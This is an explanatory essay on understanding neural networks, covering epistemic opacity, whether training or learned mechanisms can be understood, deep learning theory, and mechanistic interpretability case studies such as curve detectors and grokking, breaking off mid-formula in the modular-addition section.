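# Understanding how a model detects patterns without being able to explain its decisions

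## Three things one can know about a trained model

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat", by doing simple arithmetic with a large set of stored numbers called weights. Engineers set the weights through a training procedure rather than by hand. They choose an architecture (the layout of the arithmetic), collect data, set an objective that scores outputs, and run an update rule that repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to improve the scores. The result is a trained model, which can often detect patterns that its makers could not have written down as rules.

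A person can know how training produced a model's weights, what computation those weights carry out, or why the model gave a particular output for a particular input. Philosophers, computer scientists and neuroscientists disagree about how far these kinds of knowledge depend on one another, and especially about whether someone can understand a model and still be unable to explain its decisions. In this debate, "decision" means the model's output for a particular input and does not imply deliberation.

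### A detector with two pixels

A simple detector takes as input two neighbouring pixels of a grey image, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 255 (white). It subtracts the left pixel's brightness from the right pixel's and fires if the difference exceeds 50. If the left pixel is 30 and the right is 110, the difference is 80, so the detector fires. In neural network terms, the detector is a single unit with a weight of −1 on the left pixel, +1 on the right pixel and a threshold of 50. The units of large networks are hardly more complicated. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) describes the standard case, in which each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a simple function (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero).

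Suppose that an engineer fixed the detector's two weights and left its threshold, which started at 0, to training. The data are two pairs of pixels labelled by a person, with 40 and 120 labelled "edge" and 100 and 145 labelled "no edge". The objective is to make no mistakes on these pairs. The update rule raises the threshold by 10 after a false alarm and lowers it by 10 after a miss. The "no edge" pair has a difference of 45, so it causes false alarms at thresholds of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. Five corrections raise the threshold to 50, where the false alarms stop. The detector correctly identifies the "edge" pair, which has a difference of 80, throughout training. This history fully explains how the threshold reached 50, but the value is partly accidental, since steps of 20 would have stopped at 60.

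A global explanation describes how a model behaves over all its inputs. The detector, for example, fires when brightness rises by more than 50 from left to right, which is one kind of vertical edge. This rule covers all 65,536 possible pairs of pixel values, so there is no need to list the 21,115 that make the detector fire. Under the same rule, the detector misses edges that run from bright to dark because they give a negative difference. The rule also describes the learned mechanism, the computation that the weights carry out, in terms a person can follow.

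The model fired on 30 and 110 because 110 minus 30 is 80, which exceeds 50. This is a local explanation, an account of one decision. Here it follows from the global explanation, since anyone who has the rule can put in the two numbers.

All three questions are easy to answer for the detector, but they are still different questions. An engineer could have typed in the 50 by hand, and the detector would then have the same mechanism but a different history. The version with a threshold of 60 has a different mechanism but gives the same decision on 30 and 110. These distinctions hardly matter in such a small model, because anyone who has the numbers can work out the rule and the decision in under a minute.

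### Why the questions come apart

People cannot understand a network with billions of weights just by reading them, even though the weights are not secret. Duede calls the mathematical particulars of a deep network "fully transparent" and open to direct inspection. AI3SD's *Interpreting opacity*, a talk hosted by a research network on AI in science, starts from the puzzle that leading designers call their own systems opaque even though people know everything that goes on inside these networks, and generally know the data and training techniques too. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes networks as structurally transparent while their inner workings elude understanding.

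A person can read a number in a model without seeing what it is for. The −1 in the detector obviously subtracts, but a single weight among a billion works only in combination with a great many others, so its value alone gives no hint of what it does. Working through the calculation by hand does not help much either. If a network uses each of a billion weights once per input, a person doing one multiplication a second without sleeping would need nearly 32 years to reproduce a single output that she already had.

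*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) describes a group at the Large Hadron Collider that was considering deep learning in 2018 for sorting particle collisions, a change some physicists called "a nightmare". Of 600 million collisions detected each second, the sorting procedure keeps about 100. The physicists could choose the training procedure and read every weight, but they could not explain the decisions in terms of what made some collisions interesting and others not. Any collision the system discards is permanently lost.

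### Opacity and transparency

Philosophers of science call this condition epistemic opacity. The term comes from Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations rather than neural networks. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know every epistemically relevant element of it at that time. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

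Under this definition, opacity is a relation between a process and a person, so the same process can be opaque to a novice and clear to an expert. Not everyone uses the word this way. Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* notes that writers on AI sometimes mean a property of the system and sometimes the situation of the people who face it. Whether a process is opaque also depends largely on what counts as "relevant". Humphreys grants that this varies with the kind of process, and gives the example of a step in a proof that one reader needs and another finds too trivial to count. If every multiplication in a large network is relevant, the network is essentially opaque to all human beings because there are too many to follow, and no research will change this. But if the relevant thing is the rule that the multiplications add up to, the network may be opaque only because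 we don't yet know that rule. The definition does not settle which of these is right, and people who call networks opaque often leave it open.

In a 2021 reply to Humphreys, the philosopher Claus Beisbart drops the all-or-nothing definition of opacity and proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This suits neural networks better, since a network of fifty weights and one of a trillion surely differ in how opaque they are. Beisbart's definition also emphasizes understanding why outcomes arise, whereas Humphreys listed elements to be known.

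Creel divides the subject differently. Her concern is the opacity that troubles skilled people with full access, so she leaves aside trade secrets and lack of training, and she distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm.
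- Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with its actual hardware and data.

Knowing one of these things does not guarantee knowing another. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, computed the same function with two standard software packages and compared the results. They knew the algorithm well, but the comparison revealed coding errors that their field had not noticed. In another of Creel's cases, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon, which studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal.

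These kinds of transparency do not correspond one to one with the three questions about the detector. Creel notes in a footnote that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides learning and the one that is learned, and that functional transparency covers both. Knowing how a model got its weights is therefore functional transparency about the learning algorithm. Knowing what the model computes is functional transparency about the learned algorithm, and knowing how the weights produce that computation is structural transparency. Knowing why the model gave a particular output is closest to run transparency, but someone could know everything about a run, including every flipped bit, and still have no reason for the output that a person could understand.

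Scholars who use Creel's scheme disagree about which kinds of transparency neural networks lack. Creel allows that a person with the weights and input of a smaller network could trace every unit's response, and so would know, in a sense, how the code realises the algorithm. That person would still lack functional transparency about what the network has learned. Duede argues that networks lack both functional and structural transparency, because it is impossible to identify the high-level rules and therefore unclear how the weights implement them. Duede's reading of structural transparency seems better, since it is hard to know how weights realise a rule that one cannot state. But "impossible" is too strong, because researchers have recovered circuits, sets of connected features that together perform an identifiable step of computation, from parts of some networks.

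### Trace and explanation, cause and justification

A trace is the complete record of the arithmetic that produced one decision. For the detector, the trace (one subtraction, one comparison) is also the explanation. In larger systems, the trace and the explanation are different. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who says that if a computer followed every molecule in a glass of water, "all you would have would be a mountain of computer tape", and nobody would know how to find the turbulence or the temperature in it. An explanation has to leave out nearly all of such a record and keep what matters.

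Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down enough for a human to examine each step. Creel replies that examining a long program this way could take more than a lifetime, so the fact that it is possible in principle is of little practical use. Creel's more important reply is that even someone who finished would not learn from this how the steps interact or how much each contributed to the result.

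She raises a related objection to the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's criterion that a person must be able to step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. When an input immediately produces an error message, a person can easily follow every step but learns almost nothing about the rest of the program. So a good local explanation cannot replace a global one. It is harder to say whether a global explanation always provides the local ones, as it does for the detector, and much of the dispute about large models is about this question.

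The question of why a model made a decision is also ambiguous. It may be about the decision's cause, meaning what in the input and the weights produced it, or its justification, meaning whether anyone has good grounds to accept it. The detector fired because the two numbers differed by 80, but a shadow or a scratch on the lens could give the same numbers even if there were no object's edge there.

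We can know what caused a model's output without having good reason to believe it. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes networks that sort medical images into cancer and non-cancer using non-medical information that ended up in the image. A radiologist who learned that this caused a diagnosis could explain the diagnosis but would have good reason to reject it. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that the reverse also happens, and that astronomers can establish that an opaque method is reliable without interpreting it, provided that other methods independently check its results. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) similarly observes that philosophers' pessimism about opaque models is hard to reconcile with recent scientific breakthroughs that used them. Causes still matter,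 but a patient who asks why the software flagged her scan may want to know what in the image affected the output, or whether to believe it, and answering one question may not answer the other.

### Two readings of "we understand the mechanism"

Much of the disagreement about neural networks arises because "we understand the mechanism" can refer to either the training procedure or the mechanism the network learned. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording mean the training procedure when they argue that there may be a short account of how a network learns even where there is no short account of what it learned. Researchers who look for circuits mean the learned mechanism. One person can therefore say we understand the mechanism in the first sense, and another deny it in the second, without disagreeing about any fact.

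Philosophers have several names for this difference, which Doboszewski and Elder collect. "H-opacity" concerns how a network learns, and "w-opacity" concerns what it learns. In another pair of terms, "training-opacity" concerns why the parameters took their values given the data, and "inference-opacity" concerns why the network gives a certain output for a certain input.

Knowing a model's training set-up is not enough to know the mechanism it learned. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) argues that even if a network's layout corresponds to the steps of a known algorithm, the trained network may not carry out that algorithm, because what it computes depends on both the layout and the learned parameters. For example, if we keep the detector's architecture, a weighted sum and a threshold, but change the left weight from −1 to +1, it adds the two pixels and fires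 whenever their total exceeds 50, whether or not there is an edge between them.

Engineers can state the training recipe and repeat it, but they mostly do not know why it yields one mechanism rather than another. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says that research on the insides of networks has generally given priority to describing the mechanisms they have learned, and that explaining how and why these form remains an opportunity for future work. Existing theory helps somewhat. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* cites mathematical bounds that help explain why networks often do better on new cases after training on more data, though the bounds are loose. It also cites proofs that training settles on a solution, but these hold in simple settings. The detector's recipe also explained its result, since five false alarms at ten points each make 50, but nobody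 has a comparable explanation for a network with a billion weights.

### Kinds of explanation

Besides explaining a model's training or mechanism, one can explain a single decision without knowing the mechanism. An attribution assigns each input variable a number for its share in the decision. For the detector, the subtraction gives −30 for the left pixel and +110 for the right, although other ways of dividing the credit give other numbers. A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. If the right pixel had been 80, the difference would have been exactly 50 and the detector would not have fired.

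An explanation by similar examples cites a past case, here the training pair 40 and 120, which has the same difference as the current case and which a person labelled "edge". This can persuade people without identifying a cause. That pair never triggered a correction, so training without it would have produced the same threshold. The pair 100 and 145 set the threshold, although it looks nothing like the current case.

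| Kind of explanation | Applied to the detector firing on 30 and 110 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| By training | Five corrections raised the threshold from 0 to 50 | How did the model get its weights? |
| By mechanism | It fires when brightness rises by more than 50 from left to right | What does the model compute in general? |
| By attribution | The left pixel contributed −30, the right pixel +110 | Why this output: how much did each input count? |
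| By counterfactual | With a right pixel of 80 it would not have fired | Why this output: what would have changed it? |
| By similar examples | A person labelled the pair 40 and 120 "edge" | Why this output: which known case is it like? |

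## The view that we understand the training and not the result

An engineer can train a network to recognise objects with fewer than 100 lines of code, but the trained network consists of millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that we therefore understand such networks much better through the code that trains them than through any description of the result.

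Lillicrap and Kording offer mostly practical evidence that we understand the code. Students who are taught it come away with a meaningful grasp of how these systems work. Someone who knows the architecture, the objective and the update rule can change any of them and use the new version on a different problem, while the finished weights alone are of little use beyond the task the network already performs. Lillicrap and Kording say that even with every weight available, neither they nor anyone they know can explain how the network tells a cat from a dog.

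### Why understanding might need a short description

The argument depends on the premise that meaningful understanding requires a compact description. Lillicrap and Kording hold this tentatively, and allow that people may one day find ways to reason about systems that have no such description. Many others share the premise. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) reports that a growing number of computer scientists think that "to understand is to compress", and gives the example of Johannes Kepler, who reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws.

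Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the premise with two games. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows just three rules can't be beaten. Nobody has found anything similar for Go. Even if we count only reasonably probable games, with 800 moves and 100 options at each, there are 10<sup>1600</sup> of them, and a rule that eliminated half would hardly make a difference. More seriously, the rules of good play have a heavy tail, so after a player has learned any small number of them, the rest still contain a lot of information about how to play better. Writers of Go manuals have long tried to distil the game and have largely failed.

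Lillicrap and Kording expect recognising objects to be like Go, because much of what a recogniser needs to know is arbitrary. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and a famous song has red ones. These facts don't follow from any principle, so a person has to learn them from the world. People know roughly 30,000 categories of objects, so a network that matches human performance must store a great many such facts in its weights. Lillicrap and Kording think short models should work where the world is simple, as with the reflex that steadies our eyes when we move our heads.

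They also cite attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. One method, distillation, trains a small network to imitate a large one. As of 2019, researchers could not readily shrink them below about 100,000 free parameters, and people could not understand the smaller networks either.

This figure is weaker evidence than it seems. It reflects the methods of the time, so it doesn't rule out a smaller network. It also counts the numbers in a network, which is only one way to describe it, and some of those numbers may be redundant. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) mentions a study in which researchers could predict as many as 95% of a model's weights from the other 5%. Whether today's much larger models have a short description is a further empirical question.

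A system can also store arbitrary facts without being impossible to understand. No principle generates the entries in a telephone directory, and nobody could summarise them in a page. But one sentence explains how the directory works, and anyone can explain why looking up a certain name gives a certain number. So the argument also needs the premise that a network doesn't keep its facts in separate places where someone could find them. Lillicrap and Kording believe this, since they describe what a network learns as a distributed pattern of weight changes that is very hard to grasp. But this premise is about how networks store information, and the complexity of the world doesn't establish it.

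### Principles and data

Lillicrap and Kording suggest dividing a system that has no short description into principles, which are short, and data, which are not. They point out that research papers already do this. The papers on AlexNet, an image recogniser, and AlphaGo, a Go program, give the architecture, loss function (the objective), learning rule and optimisation method in a few equations, and then give the source of the data. Nobody can communicate the data in the same way, because a person who went through every image and label would still not understand them as a whole. On their proposal, we can understand how the principles turn the data into a working network.

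Lillicrap and Kording apply the same division to the brain and conclude that neuroscientists should study how it learns to work rather than how it works. They argue that the human genome contains at most about 6 billion bits, most of which probably have nothing to do with the brain, so the rules by which brains develop and learn may be short enough to understand even if what a brain has learned is not.

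However, the recipe for a network is short only if we leave out the data. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* calls the dataset "undeniably non-compact" and asks whether our account of vision must include all of ImageNet. The same hundred lines of code could produce a network that recognises dog breeds or one that recognises tumours, so the code can't explain the difference between them. Lillicrap and Kording would presumably agree, but this means that we understand only what all such networks have in common.

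Many neuroscientists hope for a description somewhere between the individual cells and the learning rule, and they often cite the physics of gases. Nobody can track every atom in a gas, but a few variables such as temperature and pressure predict its behaviour very well. Lillicrap and Kording reject the analogy because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting them. Each brain cell may be unique, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth, so averaging over cells would discard what the brain has learned. They add that no compact model could perform a task whose environment has no compact description. This second argument rules out a short model that performs the task as well as the brain does, but not a short account of how the brain does it.

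Lillicrap and Kording concede that someone may yet find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks. Their test of its usefulness is whether it would let us write a powerful image recogniser without training it. Researchers have since recovered circuits from parts of some networks, but they can't yet meet this test. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* remarks that people invented deep learning because it is so hard to write down a function that separates cats from dogs. The test is also very demanding, because it is possible to understand something without being able to build it, as anatomists do with hearts.

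### Whether anyone understands the training

Lillicrap and Kording assume that we understand training. Stein and Raidl (2026) deny this in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. They distinguish two kinds of opacity. Prediction opacity is our ignorance of which real-world patterns a trained network has encoded. Learning opacity is our failure to understand how the weights change during training and why training behaves as it does. They argue that learning opacity affects even the designers of a network, who have the code, the settings and all the data.

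Both sides agree that engineers know the update rule exactly, but they dispute whether this amounts to understanding training. Stein and Raidl propose a standard of "pragmatic understanding", which a person meets only if she can foresee in general terms what training will do without running it, and can steer it towards the behaviour she wants. By this standard engineers often don't understand training, much as someone can know the rules of Go without knowing who is winning. Stein and Raidl attribute the difficulty to the starting weights, feedback between the weights, and the training data.

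Before training, engineers draw a network's weights at random from a distribution. Stein and Raidl cite 2010 experiments by Glorot and Bengio on units whose response flattens out for very high or low inputs. A unit that starts on the flat part barely reacts when its weights change, so the update rule barely changes them. If many units start this way, the network may learn very slowly or not at all. In those experiments, with one such type of unit, changing only the parameters of the starting distribution changed the test error by up to 12%. In 2015, He and colleagues found a network that trained with one starting distribution but not with another.

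Stein and Raidl count these as small changes with large effects, which is debatable because widening the distribution alters almost every weight in the network. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) describes an experiment with a change that is clearly small. Researchers trained a network twice in the same way, except that the second time they changed one starting weight by a single bit, the smallest amount the computer could represent. The accuracy was 90.0% the first time and 90.12% the second, but networks with similar scores can still work differently.

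Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested whether two nearly identical training runs reach the same solution. They copied a network, slightly changed the copy's weights, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Then they gradually blended one set of final weights into the other and measured the loss at each step. If the blends do much worse than either network, the two runs have reached separate solutions. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to cause this. Reordering a network's units doesn't change what it computes, so the researchers also matched up the two networks' units before blending. This didn't help, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions.

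The same experiments show that this sensitivity is mostly confined to the very beginning of training. After only 0.5% of training, the same changes had much less effect, and networks that had already been trained once on other data were orders of magnitude more stable. The two runs also did not separate at the exponential rate that a simple model of unstable systems would predict. So Stein and Raidl are right that training can magnify tiny differences, but Kwok and colleagues give little reason to think that training is equally unpredictable throughout.

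**Feedback.** In the two-pixel detector, the threshold moved by 10 after every mistake, whatever the weights were. In a real network, how far each weight moves depends on the other weights. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight *a* and then by a weight *b*. If the input and the correct output are both 1, the squared error is (1 − *ab*)². Gradient descent, the standard kind of update rule, changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With a step size of 0.1, it adds 0.2*b*(1 − *ab*) to *a* and 0.2*a*(1 − *ab*) to *b*. If *a* starts at 0.5 and *b* at 0, the output is 0, but *a* doesn't move because its step is a multiple of *b*. It can change only after *b* has moved to 0.1, and its new value then affects the next step for *b*.

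Nobody has found a usable formula for how each of a model's millions of weights develops, and Stein and Raidl suggest that feedback may be the reason. Researchers therefore run experiments and generalise from the results, which brings the usual risks of statistical work. Some experiments favour the result the researcher wanted, some concepts lack a clear definition, and other researchers have failed to reproduce some published findings.

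**Training data.** Engineers want the data to affect what a network learns, but the effects can be hard to foresee. In 2009 Bengio and colleagues trained a network to classify shapes, first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then on more varied rectangles, ellipses and triangles. How well it did on new shapes depended on when they made the switch. In 2017 Koh and Liang altered one training image so slightly that an engineer looking at it could not have seen the difference. Training on the altered image flipped the network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

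Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because a training process without these properties would no longer learn the way neural networks do. This is too pessimistic if it means training can't be understood at all. A process can be unpredictable in detail but regular on average, and they themselves suggest that studying networks at a coarser level might be promising.

### What theory already explains

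*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, published in April 2026, collects results from a group of theorists. Its central claim is that such a theory is emerging. The paper identifies the main challenge as complexity rather than opacity, because researchers can record every weight and every update. The theorists propose a "learning mechanics" that would predict aggregate quantities, such as the average error, but not individual weights.

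Some of its results concern simplified networks. The network with weights *a* and *b* is the smallest example of a deep linear network, in which every layer only multiplies and adds. Theorists have solved the training of such networks exactly for certain starting weights and data. These networks learn the strongest relationships between inputs and outputs first, and ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. The exact solutions matter for Stein and Raidl's argument because deep linear networks are full of feedback between weights, so feedback alone doesn't make a formula impossible. However, theorists have solved only special cases of networks that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights.

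Theorists have derived other results by assuming that a network's layers are infinitely wide. They can then describe the units collectively with a probability distribution and ignore what each one does, just as physicists derive the gas law by assuming infinitely many particles. In one version of this limit, theorists can accurately predict how well the network will do on new data. However, the network's features hardly change during training, whereas much of real networks' success comes from learning new features. A second version allows features to change but is harder to analyse.

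The theorists rely on the analogy that Lillicrap and Kording reject, but the two positions are compatible. Lillicrap and Kording deny that a few averages could capture what a brain or network has learned about balloons, while the theorists use averages to describe how learning proceeds.

The theory also explains a regularity in ordinary networks. If the error is a landscape, training is a walk downhill. When engineers use all the training data at every step, the curvature in the landscape's most curved direction tends to rise to about 2 divided by the step size and then stay near that value. The 2 comes from a short calculation. In a valley with curvature *s*, the error at a distance *w* from the bottom is *sw*²/2, so the slope is *sw*. A step of size *η* subtracts *ηsw* from *w*, which multiplies it by 1 − *ηs*. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, this factor is −0.5, so each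 step lands on the other side of the valley at half the distance. With a curvature of 21, the factor is −1.1, so each step lands on the other side but farther from the bottom. The boundary is at 20, which is 2 divided by 0.1. Theorists have also worked out that real training doesn't diverge there because the growing oscillations push the weights towards flatter ground, which lowers the curvature. They still can't explain quantitatively why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

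The most useful result so far concerns the step size, which engineers would otherwise have to find by trial and error on very expensive models. Theory shows how to adjust it as a network gets wider, so engineers can tune a small model and use the same settings on a large one. The explanation is incomplete, however, because it strictly applies only to infinitely wide networks. The theory of scaling is also incomplete. A network's error on new data falls along a smooth curve called a power law as engineers add computing power, data or weights, but nobody can reliably calculate in advance how steep the curve will be.

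Reactions to these results have been mixed. *Quick paper review*, posted on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the theory for mostly explaining what was already known, and argues that even the rules for adjusting step sizes could have come from experiments or toy models. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a friendlier response from a researcher in the field, points out that deep learning reverses the usual order of physics, because we knew the fundamental laws from the start and are still working out their consequences. The same researcher has yet to find a satisfying theory of data, the part of the recipe that Lillicrap and Kording set aside as impossible to communicate.

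Theorists can explain some of what happens on average during training, but less than Lillicrap and Kording assumed. *Quick paper review* says that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm in any particular network. The theorists largely accept this. They expect their theory to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning, and they look to the study of circuits for those answers.

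### What training can tell us about one decision

An experiment with 60,000 networks shows how little we can predict about a single output from the training recipe. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, trained the networks to sort small photographs into ten categories, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. The networks' average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of only 0.15 percentage points. But only 36.2% of them classified test photograph 776 correctly.

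Someone who knows this recipe and Jordan's results can predict the next network's accuracy very closely, but for photograph 776 can say only that the network has about a one-in-three chance of being right. Seeing the network's other answers would hardly improve that prediction, because errors on different photographs were nearly independent. For example, 60.7% of the networks were right about photograph 796. If the two results were unrelated, 21.97% of the networks should have been right about both, and 21.83% were. An engineer who had kept the seed could repeat the training exactly and get the same answer, but that would not explain the decision.

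Facts about training do explain some decisions. In Stein and Raidl's example of the altered image, the network would have given another answer if one training image had been slightly different, so that image is a cause of the output. Theorists have also developed methods for estimating which training examples most affected a given output. If a network misreads a patient's scan, these methods might lead an engineer to a badly labelled scan in the training data, which she could correct. But they don't identify what in the patient's own scan the network responded to. To find that out, she would have to examine the trained network or see how its answer changes when she alters the scan.

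## The view that the learned mechanism can be read

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network by examining its units, also called neurons, and the weights between them. The field rests on the claim that the weights contain algorithms that a person can read. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made this claim early and proposed studying networks the way biologists study cells under a microscope, even if tracing the neurons and their connections took thousands of hours.

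They made three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that networks consist of features that people can understand. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve at a given angle. The second is that weights connect these features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The first two claims go against Lillicrap and Kording, who thought that what a network learns is spread across its weights in a way that is very hard to grasp. The third matters less, because if it is false, researchers can still read circuits but will have to start again with each new network.

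### Four marks of a mechanistic explanation

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. The explanation of the two-pixel detector meets all four criteria.

A model-level explanation describes the network and leaves out the software around it. In a chatbot, for example, the language model computes probabilities, and other code uses them to pick each word and may also run web searches. If a camera app sounded an alarm whenever the two-pixel detector fired ten times in a row, a model-level explanation would cover each firing but not the alarm.

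An ontic explanation refers only to things that are actually in the system, while an epistemic explanation may use a convenient fiction if it helps people predict what the system will do. For example, an engineer on a city street might find it useful to think of the detector as looking for the sides of buildings, even though it only performs a subtraction and applies a threshold.

A causal-mechanistic explanation follows every step of the process from input to output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this with explanations that cite a correlation (a detector fires more often on photographs of cities), a purpose (it is there to find edges) or a general law.

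An explanation is falsifiable if it could turn out to be wrong. As a test, Olah and colleagues suggested that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when someone edits its weights. If the explanation of the detector is right, raising its threshold from 50 to 60 will stop it firing on 30 and 85, which differ by 55.

An explanation can predict every output and still get the mechanism wrong. A list of the 21,115 pairs that make the detector fire would predict every output correctly, but the detector doesn't work by looking pairs up. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call the list behaviourally faithful. They also want explanatory faithfulness, which requires the steps of the explanation to match the network's activations, the numbers its units produce on the way to the output.

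### Curve detectors, 2020–2021

InceptionV1 is an image recogniser trained on ImageNet photographs. Its training objective scored only the final category, but one of its early layers contains ten neurons that seem to detect curves. Each responds most to curves at a particular angle, with a radius of around 60 pixels.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested whether these neurons detect curves in *Curve Detectors* (2020). They began with feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of an image to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible. The result was always a curve, even when the method also rewarded variety. This is evidence that curves cause the neurons to fire, and don't just correlate with their firing, because everything in such an image is there to make the neuron fire more.

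An image made in this way may be unlike any photograph, so the researchers also studied how one of the neurons, number 379, responded to images from ImageNet. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's responses. The neuron responded most strongly to curves in the orientation it detects, and more weakly to curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Curves more than 45 degrees from that orientation inhibited it most.

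However, most of the neuron's responses were weak, and many of the weak ones were to images in which Cammarata had seen no curve. When the researchers weighted responses by strength, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They attributed the rest to noise and labelling errors, and found faint curves in many of the images labelled as having none. This explanation is plausible, but 45% is a large share to attribute to noise and error, and photographs alone would not show whether the explanation is right.

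Drawings gave clearer results because the researchers could control them. The best drawn curves excited the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average. Corners excited them less, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the corners off. When they rotated an image, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next angle started. But changes in angle or curvature that a person could barely see sometimes shifted a response by several standard deviations, so knowing that a neuron detects curves isn't enough to predict exactly how it will respond to a particular one.

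The weights show how the network builds these detectors. Its first layers contain edge detectors, which are like the two-pixel one but larger. Later layers combine edges into lines and small, rough curve detectors. The ten neurons then combine these, each taking input from a 5 × 5 grid of positions. Olah and colleagues found that if a rough detector responds most to the same angle as the full one, the positive weights between them form an arc in the shape of the curve. If it responds most to the opposite angle, the weights along the arc are negative. The full detector therefore adds up evidence that a curve in the image bends the right way at each point, and subtracts evidence that it bends the other way.

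In a simplified version of the circuit, the arc passes through five positions, matching rough detectors have weights of +1 and opposing ones −1, and the neuron fires if the total exceeds 2. A complete arc scores 5. An arc with one piece hidden behind a leaf scores 4, so the neuron still fires. An S-shape that bends the right way at three positions and the wrong way at two scores only 1, so the neuron doesn't fire. Olah and colleagues say the real circuit also has many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

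The whole circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but it repeats itself, so a person has perhaps a fiftieth as much to learn. The ten detectors are nearly the same pattern of weights turned to ten angles, and the line and edge detectors beneath them repeat in the same way. This repetition is why people can understand the circuit, even though Lillicrap and Kording reported that people could not understand image recognisers shrunk to about 100,000 parameters.

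In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their understanding of a model's curve-detecting neurons by building replacements. They set the weights by hand, following the algorithm they had found rather than copying the trained weights. The artificial neurons approximated the trained ones on drawn curves across a range of radii and angles, but they did not handle varied colours and textures as the trained neurons did.

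Lillicrap and Kording had asked for a language that would let people write an image recogniser without training it. The hand-written circuit achieves this on a small scale, for ten neurons in an early layer. It doesn't prove that InceptionV1 finds curves in the same way, since two different circuits might respond alike to the same drawings. But the researchers took their design from InceptionV1's weights, and a misreading of those weights would be unlikely to produce a working curve detector. The time the work took is a more serious worry. Cammarata and colleagues expected to understand the ten neurons in a week and spent months on them, although they say they understood the basics at first glance.

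Many other neurons are harder to read because they respond to unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Another detects cars by finding windows above wheels, but the next layer spreads the car information over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and believe it lets a network store more features than it has neurons, which works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Superposition makes circuits much harder to follow. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

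Researchers have since tried to separate these mixtures with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. Gorton (2024) used this method in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* to find more curve detectors, which fill gaps between the angles the original neurons cover.

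*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that both the neurons and the newer features are fragments of one larger feature. Its method allows several numbers to act together as a single feature, and one such group covers every angle from 0° to 360° in a connected loop. On this account, the network represents the angle of a curve as a continuous quantity, and each detector covers part of the range. The measurements from 2020 still hold, but what used to be listed as ten parts of the mechanism is now listed as one.

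### Addition on a circle, 2023

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, read nearly all of a very small network. It was a transformer, the type behind today's language models, and they trained it to add two numbers modulo 113. Modular addition works like a 12-hour clock, where 8 plus 6 is 2 because the count starts again after 12. With modulus 113 there are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the researchers used 30% of them for training.

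The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on pairs it had not seen. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Memorising the training pairs could not have produced this accuracy, so the network must have found a more general method.

The method treats numbers as angles. On a clock with seven hours, each hour is a seventh of a turn, so 5 followed by 4 makes nine sevenths of a turn, and the hand points to 2. The network uses this fact to score every possible answer *c*, and its answer is the one with the highest score. For numbers *a* and *b* and modulus *P*, the score is a sum of cosines, one for each of several whole numbers *k*:

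score(*c*) = sum over *k* of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*P*)

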